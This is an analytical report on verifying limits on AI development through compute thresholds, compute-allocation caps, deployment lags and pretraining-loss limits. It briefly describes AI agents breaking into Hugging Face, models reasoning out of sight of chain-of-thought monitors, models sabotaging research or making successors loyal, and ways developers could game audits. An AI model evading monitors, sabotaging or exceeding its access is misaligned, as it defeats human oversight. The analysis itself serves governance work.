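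**Synthetic data.** Suppose that 5 × 10^12 of the training tokens in the worked example came from an older model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters, and that the developer kept only a quarter of what the older model produced. The older model then generated 2 × 10^13 tokens at 10^12 operations each, for a total of 2 × 10^25 operations. The Commission's rule would include these operations, bringing the new model's total to 3.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would exclude them, leaving 1.2 × 10^25, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

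The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. This gives developers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data. The developer in the example could subtract 2 × 10^25 operations from its total by doing so.

**Distillation.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Neither set of rules adds the larger model's training to the small model's total. A developer could therefore spend 10^26 operations on a large model and pass on much of its ability to a small one with an official total of 5 × 10^24. There is a practical reason for the exclusion, since developers may use one large model to train many small ones and nobody knows how to divide its operations among them. The exclusion does less harm in an agreement that covers every training run, because the developer would have to declare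 the large model too, though an undeclared large model would remain a problem.

**Discarded runs.** The Commission excludes from its count experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That wording may become outdated, because AI agents increasingly run such experiments and learn the lessons themselves. The exclusion also means the official total can be much smaller than the computation used to discover how to train the model.

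The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Erben and colleagues agree, arguing that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well whether the training uses 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. A developer that switches from 16-bit to the faster 8-bit arithmetic therefore reaches the limit in about half the time. An inspector who used the 16-bit peak speed for an 8-bit run would underestimate the total by half.

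More extreme formats are harder to fit into the formula. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with simple operations on single bits. Erben and colleagues suggest that the formula for BitNet might change from 6ND to 0.16ND, which would reduce the worked example to 3.2 × 10^23 operations. But they derive the 0.16 from energy use, so it reflects the energy each operation uses rather than the number of operations.

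When a developer starts a new run from existing weights, the Commission counts the computation that produced those weights toward the new run's total, so a developer can't lower its count by splitting one large run into two. When a different company modifies a model, it normally takes on the duties of a developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Three companies could each in turn add 30% to the computation behind the model they received, and the last version would have used 2.2 times the original computation without any of them exceeding the one-third threshold.

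A small modification can also make a large difference. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much computation as its original training.

Developers can also combine several models into one. If ten models that each took 10^25 operations are combined into a mixture of experts, the Commission's rule appears to give a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which gives 10^25. They admit that this could let a developer hide computation, but say there is no evidence of anyone doing so.

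**Inference.** Neither set of rules counts the computation used to run a finished model, yet reasoning models solve harder problems when they use more computation on each answer. Caputo argues that the EU threshold may miss this source of ability unless regulators interpret "training" quite broadly. But if the total included customers' use, a popular model could cross the threshold without becoming more capable.

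### How a fixed limit ages

As algorithms improve, even a perfect count becomes a worse guide to capability. The MIRI researchers cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, while Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that originally needed 10^26.

| Time since the original model | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
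|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, a 30% counting error is equivalent to ln 1.3 / ln 6 = 0.146 years of progress, or 53 days, and at the threefold rate to 87 days. Negotiating whether to allow a 20% or 30% error could take longer than that. The gap between the European and American thresholds is equivalent to about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate.

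These calculations use a single number for progress, but many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In his invented example, an innovation makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Estimates from the largest models may therefore overstate how quickly a small, hidden project could catch up.

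Operations also differ in how much a model can learn from them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), each token in pretraining gives the model roughly 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning on a long task, the model may generate a million tokens and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. The essay warns that these figures are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others. For example, knowing whether a program works helps a coding agent more than knowing the exact wording of an old forum comment. Still, two models trained with the same total number of operations could have very different abilities if their developers divided the operations differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

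In December 2026, Anthropic provided direct evidence that thresholds were outdated. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that many had used far fewer, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. The total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The Commission's rules would also require counting the operations used to generate any private synthetic data.

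The statement covers "most" models, so the largest may well have exceeded 10^26. But it shows that a threshold at that level can miss models near the frontier. McCandlish said relying on 10^26 alone had already left one serious case outside regulation, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic had called the figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. It expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes its own training is unusually efficient.

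BackslashN calls this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, and that worry is partly justified. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10^25 operations in about six months, and a site of that size is hard to find by satellite. However, a hidden project would also need Anthropic's methods or equally good ones. The official total leaves out the experiments that produced those methods, and McCandlish himself says computing power remains an important foundation for AI research. Copying the final run would take a rival much less computing power than repeating the research behind it, so stolen or published algorithms are a particular concern.

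### The case for a first filter

Erben and colleagues accept most of these objections and still recommend compute thresholds. Developers can estimate a run's total compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The study estimates that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before pretraining that a model will exceed the threshold. Outsiders can check the hardware figures without seeing the model's design. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold mostly exempts small companies and universities. Erben and colleagues know of no other measure that does as well on all of these points.

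The case is strongest when the threshold only selects models for closer examination. Erben and colleagues want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for regulators to evaluate in other ways. Rough counting is acceptable here because thresholds are usually set a factor of ten apart. The EU can also correct mistakes in either direction, since a developer can contest its classification and the Commission can add a model that the count missed. McCandlish similarly wants regulators to consider the size of a model's training run alongside its capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research.

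Under a treaty that bans training runs above a certain size, the operation count alone would determine whether a state had violated it. No regulator would have the authority to exempt a harmless run above the limit or include a dangerous one below it. Any dispute about how to count synthetic data or merged models could then become an accusation of cheating. The count is therefore more useful for triggering an inspection than for defining a violation.

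A filter and a cap also need to be revised in opposite directions. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because they expect 10^25 to capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They suggest that regulators then keep raising the threshold as training runs grow, so that it still selects only the largest models. Training runs grew about four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall as algorithms improve, by a factor of six each year if their efficiency grows sixfold. If both started at 10^25 operations, after one year the filter would be 4 × 10^25 or more and the cap about 1.7 × 10^24.

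## Measuring how a developer divides its computing power

A limit on single training runs leaves a developer free to experiment between them. While the developer waits for permission to train, it can test new algorithms and then use all of them in the next run. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls this build-up a "software overhang". He warns that capability could jump once regulators approve the run, and that China could steal the unused algorithms before then. His AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, would therefore limit the share of a developer's computing power that goes to capabilities R&D, the research and training that make models more capable.

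The group's own model suggests that delaying training achieves little by itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that if a developer postponed a pretraining run by six weeks but continued its research, dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

His colleagues expect much more from a limit on research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to measure and audit the share. In the blog version of the proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, very fast progress driven by AI improving AI, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

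*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also favours limiting research, and recommends a hard cap on the total computing power that AI companies put into internal R&D. It argues that six-month pauses in training, bans on new data centres and taxes on AI output would all have significant downsides.

### The August proposals

The AI Futures Project had already suggested several domestic US rules in August. The simplest was a temporary pause, which regulators could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for customers. A looser rule would reserve perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The government would adjust these minimums as it measured how capable the models were becoming.

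Under the looser rule, Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish all code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company could still use the safety share to improve its models, but its competitors could read the results. The November scheme drops the publication requirement. Instead, each company classifies its own work, and an outside auditor checks the classification.

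### From a log to a disclosure

Dean and Larsen want each company to keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry records the GPU-hours used, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. It also records the type of chip and when the work ran. The rest of the entry depends on the kind of work:

- For R&D, the company records who owns the job, its code and its data. It also links the job to any AI agent that started it and to any jobs or agents that it started in turn.
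- For customer use, it records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether that text later feeds into training. It keeps the text itself unless the customer has a contract that forbids this.
- For internal use of finished models, it records much the same information, with links to any research jobs that the models launch.
- For monitoring, it links each monitor to the work that the monitor is checking.

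AI agents now start many experiments themselves. The links let an auditor trace a coding agent in the log to the experiments it launched, even if the company has labelled the agent as ordinary office software.

The company then converts its chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The choice of unit can change the share assigned to each use as well as the total. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 H100s for customers and 50,000 GB200s for research. With the conversion rates given earlier, research takes 72% of its computing power if the parties count by speed, and 59% if they count by electrical power.

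Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates its idle capacity, which includes spare chips, chips under repair and new racks not yet in use. It publishes the allocation, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that a third-party auditor could not resolve. The auditor verifies the disclosure.

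Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company's disclosure, and their blog version shows the same company after it shifts computing power away from capabilities R&D.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
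| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The 1% in the last column is the amount needed to bring the column to 100% and the capabilities total to 20%. That total is slightly higher than the R&D line alone because customer use that feeds training also counts towards capabilities.

Parties would also have to agree on whether the share is a percentage of all chips or only of those in use. Leaving out the idle chips raises the capabilities share in the first column from 66% to 71%. The August minimums of 70% and 25% would be impossible to meet if 7% of all chips were idle, because 70%, 25% and 7% add up to 102%. Idle capacity is also an obvious place to hide research. A company at a 15% cap that secretly used its idle 7% for capabilities would be using 22% of its chips for that work. Electricity meters would help detect this, since idle chips draw much less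 power than busy ones.

In the example, most of the computing power taken from research goes to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to examine the related question of whether extra safety research should take its computing power from customers or from capability research. The model's regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe, but must limit losses to customers and may not delay any capability beyond a deadline. Taking computing power from customers and using it early for safety research reduces a starting risk of 75% to 51%, and a starting risk of 25% to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those achieved by the best rule tested that also cuts capability research.

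This suggests that a minimum for safety research could matter more than a cap on capabilities. But the regulator in Gan's model must meet a deadline for every capability, whereas Larsen and Dean are trying to buy time for a political agreement, so delay has a value to them that the model doesn't include.

### Which research counts

Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training better models, and running existing models to help with any of these. They admit they can't define the category precisely, but think the exact boundary is unimportant as long as a company can't use the exempt categories to make large gains in capability.

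Westover and Sheffield also prefer to count too much rather than too little. They exempt narrowly defined safety work so that companies can use their remaining computing power for it. They also exempt narrowly defined product development, because public access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would remove one or both exemptions if these caused too many disputes. They treat work that needs little computing power as negligible, which keeps the log manageable but means that a small experiment with an important result would barely count.

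Safety research that also improves models is the hardest case. Suppose a team develops a training method that makes a model answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. The model becomes safer, but also a better assistant that can work for longer without supervision. Under Dean and Larsen's rule this is capabilities work, so it must compete for the capped share with experiments that have no safety benefit. The rule is hard to game, but it may discourage some of the most useful safety research. Gan finds that committing to a fixed division before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, except when safety work also advances capability.

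Testing raises a similar problem. A company might run the same test to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack or to choose between two training methods. The log would show the same model, questions and GPU-hours in both cases, and only the later use of the result would distinguish them.

The computing power used to serve a customer counts as capabilities work if the company later trains on the conversation or a paraphrase of it. If a company serves a customer in March and trains on the conversation in June, its March disclosures will have understated the capabilities share. The parties would need to decide whether to correct the March disclosures or add the GPU-hours to June's total. The problem grows if companies move more computing power to customers, because they then have more conversations they could train on.

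Lifland notes that a company might also let an outside user do AI research with its publicly available model and then bring the results in-house, or it might do its own research on a competitor's model. The company's log would record the first as ordinary customer use and would not record the second at all.

### Why the basic scheme is too weak

A company that voluntarily publishes its allocation and faces no limit has little reason to distort it. If its computing power for capabilities research is capped, each capabilities job that it reports under another category lets it run another experiment. Dean and Larsen therefore conclude that their basic scheme would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown.

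A dishonest company can combine several small violations. If it keeps 2% of its computing power out of the log, mislabels 3% and obtains the equivalent of another 4% from outside, its reported share is wrong by about nine percentage points. Honest mistakes would partly cancel out, because some would make the share too high and others too low.

Dean and Larsen list seven kinds of attack. They are particularly worried about research run on outside computing power and capabilities work recorded in the wrong category, because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. A manager under a cap might sincerely come to see a borderline project as product development. Dean and Larsen would require companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither.

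Companies would also publish descriptions of a random sample of projects from the non-capabilities categories, perhaps 30 at a time, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing power in those categories belonged under capabilities, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one misfiled project. If only 2% were misfiled, the chance would be 45% for one disclosure but 97% over six disclosures, or about three months of reports. These figures assume that readers would recognise a misfiled project from its description, which the company would probably write.

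False reports should also carry a penalty. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, then moving to financial filings or a dedicated regulation with real liability. Executives could still lie, and employees could deceive them, but a chief executive who is liable for a false figure has a strong reason to check it before signing.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies have strong incentives to cheat. This figure is a projection, since no developer has yet worked under such a cap. In the blog version, they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. An error of 6% of a company's computing power would equal two-fifths of a 15% allowance.

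A trial would help show whether the estimate is realistic. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that adversaries must test a verification system to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. Otherwise a cheating party can blame a real anomaly on a malfunction, or a series of ordinary faults can destroy the agreement. Companies could run the disclosures for several months before any cap applied, to give auditors a record of normal errors.

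### Anthropic's disclosure

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic introduced three measures of the pace of AI development: how it allocates its own computing power, the share of AI research led by AI, and the oversight of AI agents. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company also explained its methods so that other laboratories could take the same measurements. It wanted to show where developers concentrate their efforts and how this changes over time. It called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and a possible means of controlling the pace of development.

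The developer measured itself, so the figures depend on its own categories. Epoch AI's estimate for the previous year offers a rough outside comparison. It uses press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI treats the training spending as R&D computing and infers that serving customers cost $2.7 billion, which would put R&D at about 60% of the combined total.

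The estimate is in dollars, so it depends on what Anthropic paid for each chip as well as how long the chip was used. It also combines safety and capabilities research and doesn't separate idle time. An accountant could produce it from the company's books, but an auditor checking a 15% cap on capabilities R&D would need the job-by-job log.

### Delaying the use of new models

Regulators could instead impose a deployment lag, or "waiting period", which would let a developer build a new model but delay its use for AI research. Under a nine-month lag, which Lifland and colleagues tentatively suggested in August, researchers could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. A related rule, a freeze, would bar developers from using any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research.

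A lag would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. It would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a halt to AI development but wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement. He proposes an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment.

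The AI Futures Project has used its model to estimate the effect of each of these measures.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
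| 60–90 day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities R&D | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The milestones differ, and each figure is very uncertain. The estimates for the longer waiting period also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Still, by these estimates, a 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress achieves more than a single six-week delay to training.

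The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal use to reallocating computing power. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the users elifland and romeo (2026) reply that caps on AI R&D computing power are about as good or slightly better. Setting politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a deployment lag has more effect in the long term. They think the two are close enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible.

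Verifying a lag requires much the same compute accounting as verifying a cap. The log records which model each job used, but the new model can still serve customers during the wait, so an auditor must distinguish customer use from internal research. Lifland points out that the auditor must also check that customers aren't doing AI research on the company's behalf and that no unlogged chips are running the new model.

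### The overhang objection

Critics of any slowdown can object that chips, algorithms or finished models would accumulate while the limit is in force, and that the developer would use them all at once when it ends. The resulting jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, because society would have less time to adapt to each new level of capability.

Lifland prefers a cap on R&D computing mainly because it slows the experiments that produce algorithms, whereas a delay to training runs lets algorithms accumulate. A lag leaves a stock of finished models that researchers can't yet use, but at any time it holds only models finished within the lag period.

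AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that advances in AI attract investment, bring in revenue, help laboratories recruit and generate useful data. If progress slows, some of these inputs should also grow more slowly, so fewer resources would accumulate than the objection assumes.

This reply is weaker for reallocation than for a general slowdown. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. If customers pay for the extra service, the developer can buy more chips and move them to research as soon as the cap ends. Raising research's share from 15% to 66% would multiply the developer's research computing by 4.4. Regulators could make this increase more gradual by raising the cap in small steps.

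A cap set at a fixed percentage also allows more research computing as the developer's total grows. If a developer's computing power tripled every year, as the world's stock roughly did in 2025, then after about 16 months 15% of its new total would equal 66% of its original total. A party that wanted to hold research computing constant would need a cap in H100-equivalents, or a percentage that fell as the total grew.

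### A first bill

California may be the first place to try the idea. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026. The bill, SB 27, would combine a cap on R&D computing with a deployment lag from 1 April 2027. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier R&D in the past year. The lag would run from the last change to a model's weights, so each update would restart it.

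The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the lag blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but find several weaknesses in its measurements. Models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are exempt from both limits, and better algorithms may already make a new model of that size stronger than the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. Each developer could also choose how to count its operations and which chips to assign to research, and so report the lowest share it could defend.

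Large developers would have to publish monthly reports on their compute allocation under the bill described in Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill wouldn't require independent verification of the reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then.

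## Using pretraining loss as a limit

Chips, operations and research shares all measure what a developer puts into its models. Pretraining loss is a property of the trained model, so it falls whether the developer uses more chips, better data or a better method.

### What loss measures

A pretrained model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For a text of T tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

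L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. Perplexity is e^L. OpenAI publishes "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, so the loss, which is their average, is 0.768 and the perplexity is 2.15. The model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but real text is never fully predictable.

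### Why loss might track capability

A good predictor can also compress text, because it only has to store corrections to its own guesses. Pachocki believes most of a model's intelligence comes from this. Understanding what a program does, for example, helps a model predict the program's next line. He thinks the many other techniques developers use mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. Raschka notes that loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds that it correlates remarkably well with how capable models seem in practice.

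As algorithms improve, a cap on operations has to be lowered, but a cap on loss could stay the same, at least for improvements in pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that an employee of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute for this reason. The employee, who posts as Tenobrus, was speaking personally.

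Loss may also track the danger that a model's reasoning escapes monitoring. Many developers monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss are better at reasoning without writing anything down, which a monitor that reads the chain of thought would miss. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, but they expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

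### What OpenAI published and proposed

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models (models that have only been pretrained) from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. It had tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss fell to about 0.76.

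*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70 (a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2), though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to detect more often that they are being tested.

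He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow. He does not give a number for the first limit. If it were in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, the parties would have to settle the details quickly, because at the pace of 2026 a developer could get there from 0.76 in about five or six months.

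The commenter Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. In that case the developers would have to choose between a very long pause and a weak milestone.

Pachocki concedes four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Laboratories' figures are difficult to compare.
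- Loss is detached from evaluations that people can act on. A loss of 0.70 doesn't tell a government whether the model can help someone attack a power grid.
- It does not account for advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows its floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach on the text.

The significance of a small improvement depends on the floor. A fall in loss from 0.70 to 0.69 would remove a tenth of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but a fifth if it were 0.65.

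### The bend in the curve

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR by fitting two straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Scaling laws, the empirical curves that relate a model's loss to its training resources, would normally predict diminishing returns.

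OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, which leaves few points for each line, and Cotra and colleagues left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. Release dates also differ from training dates, so if OpenAI held some models back longer than others, the bend could look sharper or gentler than the real change in its research.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. One possible cause is the test text, because recent models train on more code and so might improve faster on a code test than at predicting text in general. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small.

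A change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokeniser than GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. Suppose each new token covered 5% more text. A model that compressed text equally well would then have a loss of 0.945 instead of 0.90, because each prediction would cover more text. That increase would hide about two years of progress at the earlier rate, making the curve before 2026 look too flat. Correcting for this would still leave the later decline roughly four times as steep as the earlier one.

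There is some evidence against the code explanation for the bend. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured loss for 19 models with public weights on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to his main result. However, he could not run the same test on OpenAI's models.

### Converting loss to bits per byte

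Even when two laboratories report their losses honestly, the figures are not comparable, because each laboratory measures loss on its own code and with its own tokeniser. A laboratory with repetitive, well-organised code will report a lower loss than one with messy code, even if their models are equally good. When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki, he warned that readers could compare its slope with OpenAI's but not its level.

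Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower. Its models would therefore appear closer to a simple limit on loss per token than equally capable OpenAI models. OpenAI employees responded that nobody had proposed such a simple rule and that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

The adjustment is to divide the loss by the amount of text in a token:

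bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms to bits. A byte is one character of ordinary English text or code. The table compares models from two laboratories on the same text.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.289 |

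Either model could compress a million bytes of this text to about 36,000 bytes. But under a loss limit of 0.70 per token, Laboratory A could continue and Laboratory B would be in breach.

Both averages have to come from the test text itself, because a tokeniser that covers 4 bytes per token in English prose may cover fewer in code. Bits per byte in Chinese and English are also not directly comparable, because a Chinese character usually takes three bytes. American and Chinese laboratories would have to test their models on the same mix of languages, and each would prefer a mix on which its own models did worse.

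### What a common test would need

Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all frontier companies. The dataset would have to stay secret. If its text leaked into a developer's training data by accident, the developer's loss would fall and it might appear to have broken the limit. A developer that obtained the text deliberately could train its model to predict that text badly, because under a limit on loss, unlike on an ordinary benchmark, developers gain from a worse score. Davidmanheim considers loss harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agrees that this kind of sabotage would be trivial to carry out.

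A custodian would therefore hold the text and release none of it before a test. If the developer ran the test on its own machines, it could keep a copy of the text, and the custodian would need new text for the next test. If the custodian ran the test, it would need access to the model's weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

Using recent text reduces accidental contamination. Ivanov used only text published after the models' training data ended. New text may be easier or harder to predict than old text, so the custodian would need to test an old model on both. If that model scored 0.300 bits per byte on last year's text and 0.306 on this year's, the custodian would raise the limit by 2%.

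The parties would also need rules on these points:

- **Context.** Models predict better when they can see more of the preceding text, so the same model will score a lower loss on whole files than on short extracts.
- **Stage of training.** Developers would have to submit the model at an agreed point, because later training can change its predictions.
- **Training objective.** Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer might train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, instead of predicting the next token. Its loss on an ordinary test might then say little about its ability. Auditors could give such a model a short period of extra training on next-token prediction before testing it.

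### What an error of 0.01 is worth

At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, loss falls by 0.01 in 0.01 / 0.156 = 0.064 years, or 23 days. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, the same fall took 166 days. An error of 0.01 in loss therefore corresponds to much less time than it did in 2025. It also corresponds to less time than a 30% error in counting operations, which represents 53 to 87 days of algorithmic progress.

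A small test set could produce an error of this size by chance. If the negative logarithms for individual tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% margin of error with 100,000 tokens would be about 1.96 × 1.5 / √100,000 = 0.009, or 22 days of progress. With a million tokens, it would be 0.003, or 7 days. The true margins would be larger, because tokens in the same file tend to be similarly easy or hard to predict. The custodian could reduce this error by using more text, but deliberate distortion would be harder to deal with.

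### Making a model look worse

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a developer building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the first Z in the test would make its loss infinite. Any auditor would notice this, but a developer could do something less obvious.

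A developer could alter its model to assign 5% of its probability at every step to a meaningless token. Every real token would then get 95% of its previous probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.95 = 0.051. A model with a loss of 0.68 would then score 0.73, a difference equivalent to about 120 days of progress at the recent rate. The model would be just as useful, because it would still rank the real tokens in the same order. An auditor who could see all the probabilities would find the meaningless token and correct the score, but this would be impossible from the final loss alone.

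Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps to train the model further to bring out abilities that the company has hidden. They expect auditors to catch flagrant gaming and the standard to improve over time. Choices with an innocent explanation, such as an odd tokeniser or training data that happens to make predictions worse, are harder to judge. A company might let an independent auditor examine those choices, but a government is much less likely to show a rival how its best models are made. Between states, a loss limit may therefore be harder to verify than a limit on chips, even though loss is a better guide to capability.

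### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan values pretraining loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises three drawbacks he sees in using it as the basis for a limit. Loss does not show gains from reinforcement learning, developers can alter it by changing how they organise training or format the test, and a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

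His evidence for the first drawback compares models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4o and o3, which Lorica also compared, are part of a larger set:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

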